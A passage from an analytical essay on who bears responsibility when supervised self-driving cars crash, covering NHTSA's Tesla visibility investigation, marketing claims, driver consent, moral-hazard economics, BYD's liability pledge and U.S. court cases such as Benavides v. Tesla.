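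In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or may not have known that they were responsible for intervening. NHTSA also asks about the "FSD Degraded" alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow in 2024, removing its chime. A driver who is properly watching the road is more likely to notice a chime than a yellow message on a screen. Tesla may still have had a good reason for the change, since people learn to ignore alarms that sound too often.

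NHTSA also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator thinks is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive but doesn't prove what Tesla knew.

Tesla could answer that an attentive driver can see fog and glare without being told about them. That answer is strong when the driver can barely see the road, because anyone would then know to slow down. It is weaker when the driver can see the car ahead quite clearly, because that driver has no reason to suspect that the cameras can't detect it. If the system usually warns about poor visibility, the lack of a warning may also reassure the driver.

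NHTSA had not finished its analysis by 6 August 2026. Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), issued that day, extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about its software changes and how it keeps drivers ready to intervene. The other responses were due on 12 August, including Tesla's reasons for changing the alert and its assessment of how well owners understand the system's limits in poor visibility. In July, NHTSA was still describing the problem as an alleged defect, so citing EA26002 as proof that the cars are defective goes too far.

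### Names, advertisements and fine print

Tesla responds to drivers who blame its software by saying that its warnings are explicit. When two owners blamed self-driving features for their accidents in 2016, the company said that data from the cars contradicted them and that it had clearly warned drivers how to use the features, Fortune (2016) reports. On-screen prompts remind drivers that the car is not autonomous and needs active supervision, according to The Herald's *Tesla’s Autopilot may be ‘unsafe at any speed’* (2024). Tesla added "Supervised" to the product's name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers.

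A warning to pay attention at all times is a good reply to a driver who claims he didn't know he had to watch the road, but a poor one to a driver who was watching and didn't know what to watch for. The warning applies to every possible fault, so the driver can't learn from it that a particular fault is likely in the next hundred metres.

Tesla has also contradicted its warnings in public. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples of Tesla's marketing and posts by its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks the company whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. Tesla promises on its website that the system "Drives for You" and mentions active supervision in a footnote in smaller print. When someone on X asked whether he could text while using a particular version, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also promoted a video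 in which a driver makes espresso, leans back until the steering wheel is out of reach, and says he could even take a nap.

The weather examples are the most relevant to the engineering analysis. When someone posted that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's account claimed that the system could drive in a whiteout. An owner who believed these posts would have less reason to take over in fog, even if he took the general warning seriously and watched the road.

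NHTSA chose these examples and has asked about them but has not ruled on them. Many owners may never have seen the posts, so a driver who says the posts misled him should be able to show that he read them. But a company can't easily insist that drivers should have believed the footnote when its chief executive was telling them something else.

A related problem is that Tesla advertises Full Self-Driving to older drivers as a source of freedom, while its support page cautions that none of the system's features can replace an attentive person at the wheel. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a video that Tesla posted in July 2026 of Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego who uses the system to visit her family and run errands. "I don't have to wait for someone," she says. In March, Tesla had reposted a video of an 87-year-old trying the system in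 a Cybertruck, with the message that it "can give you back your freedom". Musk has also claimed that it "enables safer mobility for senior citizens".

Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that slow reactions, poor vision or memory problems would make someone a poor backup for the software. White makes his living from injury claims, but his point is hard to answer. People who need the automation because they can no longer react quickly can't step in quickly when it fails.

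Age alone doesn't show that someone is a bad supervisor, and Lois may be an excellent one. Some older people would drive without the software anyway, and it may make them safer. Tesla could support that claim by comparing crash rates for older drivers with and without the system. But arguing that the software makes up for a weak supervisor differs from the supervision defence, which relies on the supervisor to correct the software's mistakes.

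Owners' beliefs about the system's limits may differ from what Tesla has told them. In 2023 Nordhoff and colleagues published interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and the beta version of Full Self-Driving. According to Mukherjee and colleagues' summary, some users knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or unclear about its limits. A warning that drivers are responsible may deter people who knowingly break the rules, but it does little to help people who don't know the limits. The interviews show that both kinds of misuse happen, but they weren't designed to measure how common each is among Tesla owners.

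### An expert at the wheel

Raffi Krikorian knew far more than most owners about how self-driving cars fail. He had run Uber's self-driving division for two years, and his team had trained safety drivers on when and how to intervene. In his *Atlantic* essay *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026), he describes what happened when his Tesla Model X made a turn on a residential street in the San Francisco Bay Area.

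On a Sunday in autumn 2025, he was taking his son to a Boy Scouts meeting on a route he had driven hundreds of times. Full Self-Driving was on, and his hands were on the wheel. The wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a concrete wall. He had a concussion, his children were unharmed, and the car was a write-off.

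Krikorian had used the system for three years, at first only on motorways. One day he tried it on a local road, and it worked well enough that he made a habit of using it there. He said the car drove flawlessly until the crash, so his experience had given him no warning about that turn. He knew from his work that such systems fail and that they make their drivers complacent, but he didn't know what this version of the software might do on this street.

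Krikorian's account can't establish what caused the crash. His memory of it is hazy, and he relies partly on what one of his sons saw from the back seat. He doesn't know what the system was doing, and he declines to say that Tesla's technology crashed the car. His own steering may have contributed. The car's data might show the cause, but he writes that some owners who ask Tesla for their data receive only fragments. Tesla did not respond to his request for comment.

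Even so, Krikorian's account is useful evidence against the idea that a well-informed owner can make up for what the company doesn't disclose. A safety driver in one of his old test cars could have asked at the morning briefing whether the latest software had trouble with sharp turns, but as an owner he had no one to ask.

### What clicking "accept" can license

A company may reply that the driver agreed to watch the road because, before using the feature, the owner clicked "accept" on terms that made this the driver's responsibility.

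This consent has some moral weight, because adults may take risks with their own safety, as climbers and skiers do, and may take on duties by promising to perform them. An owner who accepts the terms and then watches a film while the car drives has broken a promise, and can't complain that nobody told him to look at the road.

People can consent to a risk only to the extent that they understand it. A patient who signs a consent form for surgery accepts its ordinary dangers, but not the danger of an anaesthetic machine that the surgeon knows has been failing and hasn't mentioned. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a "crisis of informed consent" in partial automation, in which people use systems without understanding their limits or being trained to supervise them.

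People often agree to risks they can't specify, so an owner can accept the risk of faults that the company hasn't discovered, but not of faults that it has discovered and kept to itself. Similarly, someone who joins an expedition to an unmapped cave accepts dangers that the guide doesn't know about either. If the guide knows that one passage floods and doesn't say so, the visitor hasn't agreed to risk drowning there.

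An owner who accepted the terms two years ago agreed to supervise an earlier version of the software, which may have had a louder alert. The wording of the terms may have changed too. A reader's comment on *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post about drivers taking over from automation, quotes an Electrek report that Tesla had added the word "supervised" to old purchase agreements. Owners had signed them between 2016 and early 2024, when Tesla was selling "Full Self-Driving Capability". Electrek said it had confirmed this with several owners. If the report is right, the altered agreements are not evidence of what those owners accepted when they paid.

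Consent also can't give drivers an ability they lack. A driver may promise to catch every mistake the car makes, but the promise offers no protection if a mistake becomes visible only half a second before the crash. The company that drafted the promise is in a better position than the driver to know this.

### People who never clicked

Even a driver's fully informed consent would cover only the driver. The fatal crash in the visibility investigation killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik, and no agreement between Tesla and its customer could have waived the pedestrian's claim to safety. Similarly, a homeowner and a roofer can agree that the homeowner will shout before a tile falls. Their agreement may settle which of them pays if the tile hits someone, but it doesn't give them the right to endanger passersby.

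Passengers chose to get into the car, but few will have read the terms, and Krikorian's children could hardly have negotiated them.

It is doubtful that pedestrians consent to the dangers of traffic by using the road, because most people can't avoid crossing roads. If they accept any risk, it is the ordinary risk from drivers who obey the rules. They can't agree to an extra risk from a fault they have never heard of, in a car that looks like any other.

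A better argument is that the public consents through its government, which allows these cars on the road. Governments must permit some risks that individuals never agreed to, or nobody could drive. But this permission is only as informed as the regulator that gives it, and in March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know which cars had the updated visibility software.

A company could also argue that pedestrians have no complaint if a supervised car is less likely to hit them than an ordinary one. That would be a good argument if the supervised car were in fact safer, and it wouldn't depend on anyone's consent. The company would have to prove the car is safer with crash rates for the car and its driver together. The driver's click on "accept" doesn't show whether it is.

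## Finding who gains when the fault is left in place

A company that knows of a fault can fix it, warn drivers about it, or leave it alone and rely on them to brake. Leaving it alone saves the company money as long as other people pay for most of the crashes. This is moral hazard, and even a company with no intention of cheating anyone will tend to spend its safety budget on the crashes that cost it most.

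### The company's calculation

Every carmaker decides how much to spend on safe automated driving, including engineers, testing, sensors and people to read crash records. The first few million dollars may prevent a lot of harm, but eventually an extra dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm. A company that paid for all the harm would stop spending at that point. The driver's duty to brake moves part of the cost of each crash to the driver, the driver's insurer, or a victim who never recovers the full loss. The company still pays the whole cost of prevention but receives only part of the saving, so it stops spending sooner.

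A company looking only at cost fixes a fault when:

*s* × *H* > *F*

Here *s* is the company's share of the harm, *H* is the expected harm the fix would avoid, and *F* is the cost of the fix.

The invented fleet's software mishandles 1,000 hazards a year, which causes about 60 crashes. If the average crash does $500,000 of harm, the fault costs $30 million a year. Suppose a $10 million fix would prevent all of these crashes. If we count only the first year's savings, the company makes the fix only if it bears more than a third of the harm. If it bears 20%, it would spend $10 million to save itself $6 million, so it leaves the fault in place. Other people then lose $24 million, and society is $20 million worse off than with the fix.

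Moral hazard usually leads a company to do too little rather than nothing. Here are four invented fixes for one model of car, each of which prevents different crashes:

| Fix | Cost | Harm avoided | Share of harm at which the company makes the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a warning louder | $1 million | $20 million | More than 5% |
| Switch the feature off in low sun | $5 million | $25 million | More than 20% |
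| Retrain the software | $10 million | $30 million | More than 33% |
| Add a second type of sensor | $60 million | $80 million | More than 75% |

Each of the four fixes prevents more harm than it costs. A company that bears 25% of the harm makes only the first two, and can truthfully cite them as evidence that it takes safety seriously. But by skipping the other two, it leaves $110 million of harm that it could have prevented for $70 million.

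Fixing a fault can have drawbacks beyond the engineering expense. For example, Uber's cars might have given a worse ride if the company had not suppressed emergency braking. Looking for faults also costs money, and a company that bears little of the harm has less reason to look. It may prefer not to know, because a crash record that nobody at the company has read is weak evidence that it knew about a fault.

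The formula describes a financial pressure, but many engineers and managers would fix a dangerous fault anyway. An unfixed fault doesn't prove moral hazard, because the company may not have known about it or found a fix that worked. Better evidence would be a budget or internal message showing that the company turned down a fix because drivers were supposed to brake.

### Shifting risk to people and to machines

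*On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, by NASA researchers Morris, Maddalon and Miner, describes two categories of moral hazard. In the first, the owner of an autonomous system uses it without accepting full responsibility for its mistakes, which shifts the risk to somebody else. The owner may also keep quiet about known defects. In the second, people come to trust a machine and take more risks around it. For example, a pedestrian might step in front of a self-driving car, trusting that such cars always stop.

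Morris and colleagues make an exception for a seller who discloses every known fault and sells the product "as is". This makes economic sense if the buyer will pay for the harm. If the invented fleet has 100,000 cars, the fault costs an average of $300 per car per year. Buyers who knew this and expected to pay for the crashes would want about $300 off the price. The company would lose $30 million in revenue by leaving the fault in place, so it would spend the $10 million to fix it. Well-informed buyers can therefore restore the incentive that the driver's duty took away.

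The exception doesn't protect people outside the sale. In an example from the same paper, a student called Billy buys a drone to film a parade. The seller all but guarantees that it is safe and doesn't mention that this model routinely loses navigation and communication. The drone falls on Melissa, who is marching in the parade, and cuts her. If the seller had told the truth, Billy might have got a cheaper drone, but Melissa might still have been hurt in the same way. Pedestrians are also outside the sale, so they don't benefit from a discount on a car that might hit them.

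Morris and colleagues put Uber's operator in Tempe in the second category. They think the car had driven so well that she felt "insured against loss" and shifted the risk to the automation. They reject the suggestion that she cared more about television than human life.

But the driver wasn't insured. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Zarra's *The cost of AI-driven accidents*, a draft paper on the economics of liability. She more likely took the risk because she didn't expect a crash. A heavier penalty can make an insured person more careful, but it has much less effect on someone who never expects to face it. Morris and colleagues call their paper speculative. The term "moral hazard" fits their first category better than their second.

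### Why no simple split of the loss works

If the company pays too little, making it pay for everything would fix that but give drivers less reason to watch the road. They could still be hurt or prosecuted, but they would no longer have to pay. Zarra argues that Level 2 and Level 3 cars require more precautions from both the maker and the user, while tempting the user to rely too much on the technology.

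Economists call this two-sided moral hazard. Suppose that drivers in the invented fleet could prevent another $20 million of crashes by watching more closely, but would give up as much as $15 million to avoid the effort. They will watch more closely only if they bear more than three-quarters of the loss, and the company will pay for its $10 million fix only if it bears more than a third. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no split achieves both. If the drivers would give up only $6 million to avoid the effort, an even split would achieve both. But no split can guarantee that both sides take every worthwhile precaution, because each would have to bear the entire loss.

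Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When people produce something together and nobody can observe how hard each of them works, no rule that simply divides what they produce will get all of them to make the efficient effort. One solution is to bring in an outsider, so that the team members' shares don't have to add up to the total. After a crash that does $1 million in damage, for example, the company could pay the victim $1 million and the driver could pay the state the same amount. Both would then face the full cost, but few drivers have $1 million, and both would have a strong reason to hide the crash.

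Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross apply the problem to products in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (1985). The seller decides how well to make the product and the buyer decides how carefully to use it, and neither can check what the other has done. The buyer would be careless under a full warranty and the seller would be careless without one, which helps explain why warranties often cover only part of a buyer's loss.

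Courts can do better than a fixed split because they can investigate what each side did. Under a negligence rule, a company pays if it took less care than the law required. One version of the standard compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. A company that skipped the $10 million fix would owe the full $30 million, so it would make the fix. It would then owe nothing for the remaining crashes. If drivers bore the cost of those crashes, they would have a strong reason to watch the road.

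To apply this standard, a court has to know which fixes were available and what they would have cost, and most of that information is in the company's files. It also has to predict how drivers will behave. In 50 of the invented fleet's 60 crashes, the driver has time to brake but doesn't. A court that assumed drivers always do their duty would count only the other 10 crashes, which cause $5 million of harm. It would conclude that a $10 million fix wasn't worth making and the company wasn't negligent. So the supervision defence can help a company twice, first by lowering the standard of care it has to meet, and then by shifting the damages to the driver if it still falls short.

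### What drivers can change

Making drivers pay is useful only if it changes what they do. People's vigilance declines even when they are trying hard, and charging them for lapses they can't avoid won't prevent those lapses. If the drivers in the example couldn't prevent the extra $20 million of crashes however hard they tried, making them pay a share of the loss wouldn't help them prevent any of it. The need to keep drivers attentive is then no reason to spare the company any of the cost.

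But drivers do decide whether to pick up a phone, drive when tired, or switch the system on at all. Suppose that 20 of the 50 failures to brake result from choices like these, and the other 30 happen because the driver's mind wandered despite their best efforts. A penalty could prevent at most those 20, unless it persuaded people to use the automation less.

Drivers can also be penalized in ways other than paying a share of the crash costs. Police can fine a driver for holding a phone, and a car can suspend its automated steering after repeated warnings. These penalties can follow soon after the bad choice, even without a crash, whereas most drivers never expect to pay for one. They also leave the company's share of the crash costs unchanged, so the law can discourage phone use without reducing the company's incentive to fix its software.

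### Recalls, reputation, punitive damages and insurance

A company that leaves a fault in place may lose money in ways the formula omits. If the company bears 20% of the $30 million, the $10 million fix must save it another $4 million to break even.

A regulator can order a recall regardless of the company's calculation, but this can take years. NHTSA's investigation of Teslas in poor visibility was still unfinished in August 2026, nearly three years after the fatal crash it covers. Many recalls now consist of a software update, which costs far less than bringing cars into a workshop. Companies therefore have less reason to fear a recall, but fixing the fault voluntarily is also cheaper.

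Bad publicity can cost a company more than any court award, as Uber found when it had to stop its tests after the Tempe crash. But it pushes a company to fix a fault only if the public blames the company. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, people blamed the software less when a human supervisor had also failed, so having a driver to blame may protect a company's reputation as well as its money. Buyers also have to hear about the fault, which is harder when the company redacts its crash reports.

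Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss, which could in principle correct for a company paying only a small share of the harm it causes. If a company normally pays for a fifth of that harm, making it pay five times as much restores its full incentive to prevent it. But courts generally reserve punitive damages for especially bad conduct, and a company that merely spends too little on safety will often avoid them.

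A company whose insurer pays for its crashes has less reason to prevent them, unless the premium rises with the risk or the company pays the first part of each claim. Drivers' insurance can give the company more reason to prevent crashes if faulty cars cost more to insure and buyers notice. In 2025 the Chinese insurer PICC found an average loss of 47,000 yuan per vehicle in assisted-driving accidents, 35% more than in conventional crashes, according to Gasgoo's *First Case of City Navigation Underwriting*. This doesn't show that assisted cars crash more often, and they may just cost more to repair. To charge more for a particular fault, insurers would need to know which software was driving in each crash, and the carmaker holds most of that data.

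### BYD's promise to pay

Chinese carmakers have often blamed crashes on inattentive drivers and described their software as only assisting the driver, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. But in July 2025 BYD, China's biggest car brand, promised to cover losses from crashes during automated parking. Owners could file claims with its after-sales staff without involving their insurers, according to The Standard's *BYD makes safety pledge for cars with proprietary assisted driving in China*. BYD said its parking system was equivalent to Level 4, so drivers could stop paying attention under certain conditions.

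BYD's promise had no payout limit, covered second-hand owners and did not affect insurance premiums, according to Deep News' *Li Yunfei* (2025). BYD would therefore bear close to 100% of the economic loss from the crashes the promise covered.

BYD had reason to think its promise to pay for parking crashes would be cheap. Li Yunfei, its head of public relations, said the chance of an accident was less than one in a million. After seeing that figure, BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, decided to cover existing cars immediately instead of waiting for a software update. The figure presumably refers to each use of the parking system. About a million cars had BYD's God's Eye driving system at the time. If each parked itself twice a day, there would be at most about 730 accidents a year. At an invented average of 5,000 yuan per accident, BYD would pay less than 4 million yuan a year, or about 4 yuan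 per car. BYD apparently took on the cost because it already thought the system was safe, so the promise is weak evidence that paying for crashes led it to fix anything.

Drivers did use the parking system more. On 28 July, less than three weeks after the promise, a BYD executive said use had risen from between 30% and 40% to over 60%, according to KrASIA's *BYD says it will stay the course on assisted and smart driving*. newmobility.news' *BYD pays out if its ADAS systems fail* (2026) cites BYD data showing a rise from 21% to 93%. The two starting points don't match, and it isn't clear whether the percentages are of owners or of parking manoeuvres. BYD also released a major software update in July, which may explain some of the rise. Greater use doesn't show that parking became safer, which would require crash rates from before and after the promise.

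In May 2026 BYD extended the promise to its assisted driving on city streets, for one year and only in China (BYD, 2026). The system is Level 2, so BYD could have relied on the supervision defence. Tesla, BMW and Hyundai leave responsibility with the driver, while Mercedes accepts it for some Level 3 crashes, as Smy notes in *BYD to accept liability for accidents caused by its self-driving system*.

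BYD promised to pay for repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries, again without a limit. The cover excludes motorway navigation, adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Drivers must pass a test in BYD's app before they first use the city system. The cover pays only for economic losses and leaves any legal consequences with the driver, according to laSexta's *BYD da un paso inédito*.

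The first known claim came a day after the announcement. A driver in Shenzhen, identified as Ms Chen, was using the city system when her car scraped the one ahead. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the system took no emergency action, and she braked only during the impact. BYD agreed to pay by the following afternoon rather than argue that she should have braked sooner. But Chen had already posted about the crash online, and refusing the first claim would have brought bad publicity. A minor scrape also gives little indication of how BYD would handle a claim over a fatal crash.

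On paper, these terms deal fairly well with two-sided moral hazard because they give both sides a reason to be careful. BYD pays if the driver used the system properly, and a driver who misused it has to rely on ordinary insurance. However, BYD decides through its own technical inspection whether the driver or the system was at fault. The Chinese motoring blogger 大船说车 (2026) objects in *比亚迪兜底后首起车主剐蹭来了，值得关注的不是撞没撞 而是怎么赔* that BYD is acting as both player and referee. The blogger also complains that BYD has not published a standard for calculating payments or a way to challenge its decisions.

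A Level 2 driver is always supposed to be watching, so BYD could find a reason to blame the driver for almost any crash. The more often it did so, the less of the cost it would actually pay. It could also let the promise expire after a year if claims became expensive.

Other Chinese companies offer more limited protection. *不只是“有没有兜底”，辅助驾驶责任承接进入新阶段*, a blog post favourable to BYD (卉眼识车, 2026), reports that Yinwang, which sells Huawei's driving software, pays only for losses beyond what the owner's insurance covers, and pays at most 100,000 yuan for damage to the car. Yinwang doubled that cap and extended the cover from one year to three when it raised the software's price from 32,000 to 36,000 yuan. Caps give a company the least reason to prevent the worst crashes, because a company that pays at most 100,000 yuan saves nothing by reducing the damage from 500,000 yuan to 200,000.

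BYD's promise may push its rivals to offer more. Gasgoo's *BYD "Underwrites" City Navigation* argues that they must either take on similar costs or look less willing to stand behind their products. The article is promotional in tone, but the pressure it describes is plausible.

### Whether liability delays safer cars

The usual objection to making companies pay more is that they will release automated cars later, or not at all, and that people will die in crashes the cars would have prevented. This is a serious objection, because a company doesn't collect all the benefits of a safer car. Suppose new software prevents 100 deaths a year that human drivers would have caused, but causes 20 others, so that 80 fewer people die. The company may have to pay for the 20 deaths, but nobody pays it for the 100 it prevented, except to the extent buyers pay more for a safer car. Full liability could then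 keep a life-saving product off the market.

But excusing the company leaves drivers, their insurers and the victims' families to bear the losses from the 20 deaths, and so to subsidise the technology. If the public wants safer cars sooner, it can pay for them through taxes.

A government can also help the company without weakening its reason to fix faults. In the earlier example, a $10 million fix avoids $30 million of harm. If the law makes the company pay only 20% of the harm, leaving the fault in place costs it $6 million, so it doesn't make the fix. If the law instead makes it pay the full $30 million, but the government gives it $24 million a year however many crashes it has, leaving the fault in place still costs it $6 million. But if it makes the fix, it spends $10 million, keeps the $24 million and comes out $14 million ahead. The grant is worth as much as the liability discount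 to a company that leaves the fault in place, but it preserves the company's reason to make the fix.

The objection is also weaker when the company already knows about the fault. Some faults appear only after millions of miles on the road, and a company that feared ruin over each one might never release the feature. But a company that knows its cameras fail in low sun can switch the feature off then while it works on a fix. Drivers would lose the feature for a few trips and keep whatever safety benefit it offers on the rest.

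The form of the liability may matter as much as the amount. Zarra thinks fully autonomous machines are still far off, and she worries that rules written for them would discourage investment in the cars people use now. She recommends combining safety regulation with liability rules that fit the degree of automation. Predictable rules would also help companies, which can budget more easily for a steady stream of claims than for a rare and enormous one.

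BYD's offer to pay for crashes is some evidence against the objection, since the company made it to get more people to use its software. But BYD is a huge company, and it started with parking, where crashes happen at low speed and cost little. A small company with an equally safe car might go bankrupt from a single large claim, so it would probably need insurance before making the same promise.

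## Dividing responsibility after a crash: what courts have decided

Most carmakers, unlike BYD, have not promised in advance to pay, so after a serious crash a court may have to decide whether the driver's failure to brake excuses the company from liability. American courts have dealt with only a few of these cases. Prosecutors have won convictions against one safety driver and one private owner, and in 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash in which the driver, by his own admission, wasn't looking at the road.

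### What a court has to decide

In a civil claim, "who was responsible?" is really several questions:

- Did the driver breach a duty, for example by failing to watch the road?
- Did the car have a defective design, or inadequate warnings about its limits?
- Did the driver's breach cause the harm, and did the defect?
- If both did, does the driver's fault end the company's liability or only reduce what it pays?

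The supervision defence often confuses whether the driver breached a duty with whether the company's design was defective. Proving the driver's breach does not settle whether the design was sound. A death can also have more than one legal cause. Something usually counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and this can be true of both the driver's lapse and the software error.

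A criminal court decides only whether the defendant committed the offence, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt. It doesn't divide responsibility between the defendant and anyone else, so a driver can be convicted whether the company was heavily at fault or not at fault at all.

### When the driver's fault helps the company

American lawyers usually call a new act that ends an earlier wrongdoer's liability a superseding cause. Courts generally ask whether the earlier wrongdoer could have foreseen the act. Suppose a contractor digs a hole in a pavement and doesn't fence it. The contractor is still liable if a pedestrian reading a newspaper walks into the hole, because distracted pedestrians are one reason for fencing holes. The contractor has a much better argument against liability if a stranger throws the pedestrian in. A distracted driver is more like the newspaper reader,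 because companies expect drivers to get distracted and install driver monitoring for that reason.

Under comparative fault, the driver's carelessness reduces the damages the company owes but does not eliminate them. A jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, which determines its share of the damages. States differ on what happens when two wrongdoers injure an innocent bystander. In some, the bystander can collect the full amount from either one. In Florida, each generally pays only its own share, so if one has no money, the bystander does not receive that share.

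The older "last clear chance" rule comes from a time when even slightly careless claimants got nothing. Judges softened this by letting a careless claimant win if the defendant had the last clear opportunity to avoid the harm. In the English case *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey on a road with its front legs tied together, and a wagon ran it over. The owner still recovered his loss because the driver could have avoided the donkey by taking proper care. Most American states dropped the rule when they adopted comparative fault, since juries could then reduce a careless claimant's damages instead of refusing them.

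Judges devised the last clear chance rule to help careless claimants, and it offers a company little protection against a bystander who did nothing wrong. The supervision defence can sound like an appeal to this rule because a supervising driver nearly always has the last opportunity to brake. If courts held the last person able to prevent a crash wholly responsible, they would clear the company in almost every case.

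### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, handled the Tempe crash case for Maricopa County. In March 2019 she wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and that the police should further investigate its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez (Fortune, 2019).

That phrase states a conclusion without giving a reason. One possible reason is that companies are hard to convict of homicide, because prosecutors generally have to find somebody senior whose own recklessness or negligence they can attribute to the company. At Uber, programming the one-second pause, cutting the number of operators from two to one and failing to review recordings were separate decisions, and each is easier to defend alone than in combination with the others. Polk also wrote her letter months before the NTSB blamed Uber's poor safety culture in its final report.

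Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of one year in prison, according to KTNV. In July 2023, before any trial, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Under the plea agreement, her conviction could become a misdemeanor if she completed the probation. She had told police that Elaine Herzberg "came out of nowhere", and it may well have seemed that way to her because she had been looking down.

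Vasquez's plea to endangerment didn't require prosecutors to prove that she caused Herzberg's death, because endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of death or injury. The plea also meant that no jury considered whether the safeguards Uber had switched off affected her guilt. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil jury divided the loss between Uber and Vasquez. As a result, the best-documented crash of a supervised car led to no ruling on whether a human driver's ability to brake can excuse unsafe automated driving.

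### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S ran a red light at 74 mph in Gardena, near Los Angeles, and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Civic. The Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, was believed to be using Autopilot, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*.

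In October 2021, Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Aziz Riad, who worked for a limousine service, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving partial automation. He first pleaded not guilty, but in 2023 he accepted a conviction by pleading no contest to both counts, with gross negligence. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years but received probation, according to Fortune (2023). Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash* gives the term as two years.

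A driver who runs a red light has less excuse than one whose car misses an unexpected obstacle, because anyone watching the road can see the light from a distance. According to Tesla, its chief executive cautioned that Autopilot did not account for traffic lights in that period. A driver who knew this had no reason to wait and see whether the car would stop. But because Aziz Riad didn't contest the charges, prosecutors never had to prove at trial what he knew about Autopilot or what he was doing as he approached the junction.

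In December 2023, news broke that Aziz Riad would pay $23,000 in restitution for the Gardena crash, the same week as Tesla's recall over Autopilot's controls. NHTSA had investigated that crash, among others, before the recall. One victim's widow blamed both Riad and Tesla and thought probation too lenient, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). The criminal court could act only on her complaint against Riad, because Tesla wasn't on trial.

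### A dropped phone in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the most useful case for judging the supervision defence because the driver was plainly at fault and a jury still had to decide whether Tesla was also liable. The facts come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims and expert evidence could go to trial.

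George McGee bought a 2019 Model S with Autopilot, hoping it would help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On the night of 25 April 2019, he was using it on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit rural road that ends at a T-junction. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph there. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode that limit but left the automatic steering on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

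The car passed a stop sign, crossed the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later accepted that the junction was in clear view for at least 1,000 feet (about 305 metres). A car travelling at 62 mph needs about 48 metres to stop under hard braking, so an attentive driver would have had roughly nine seconds to start braking. That is more than twice as long as in Tempe, even counting from when Uber's radar first detected Herzberg. Both sides agreed that McGee could have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to do so.

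The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning of them and didn't brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed a visual alert. By then the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe, so even if McGee had immediately braked hard, he would probably have hit it, though at a much lower speed.

Tesla's records also showed that McGee had 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he owned the car, each time being locked out of Autopilot for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not given him more training or significantly restricted his use of the feature.

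McGee understood only some of the system's limits. He knew that it wouldn't stop for stop signs or red lights, and that watching for them was his job, but he testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car. Even with those beliefs, he would still have had to watch for the stop sign, though he might have thought that looking away was less dangerous than it was.

### The alleged defects and Tesla's answers

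Florida law has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and omitting that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. The plaintiffs alleged three design defects and a failure to warn. Tesla responded to these claims most fully in a post-trial motion (Tesla, 2025).

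| Alleged fault | The plaintiffs' case | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on where Autopilot worked | The manual said automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car allowed it on Card Sound Road | Only one 2019 model, a Cadillac, had such a limit, and it was built for hands-free driving |
| Weak driver monitoring | The car checked for hands on the wheel and had no camera to check the driver's eyes | Only four models then used a camera for this |
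| No automatic braking | The car detected the Tahoe and did nothing | No 2019 system was designed to brake for a vehicle outside its lane, and doing so would cause false alarms |
| Inadequate warnings | Drivers had trouble finding the system's limits in a manual on the touchscreen | The manual and the screen warned drivers repeatedly, and McGee never read the manual |

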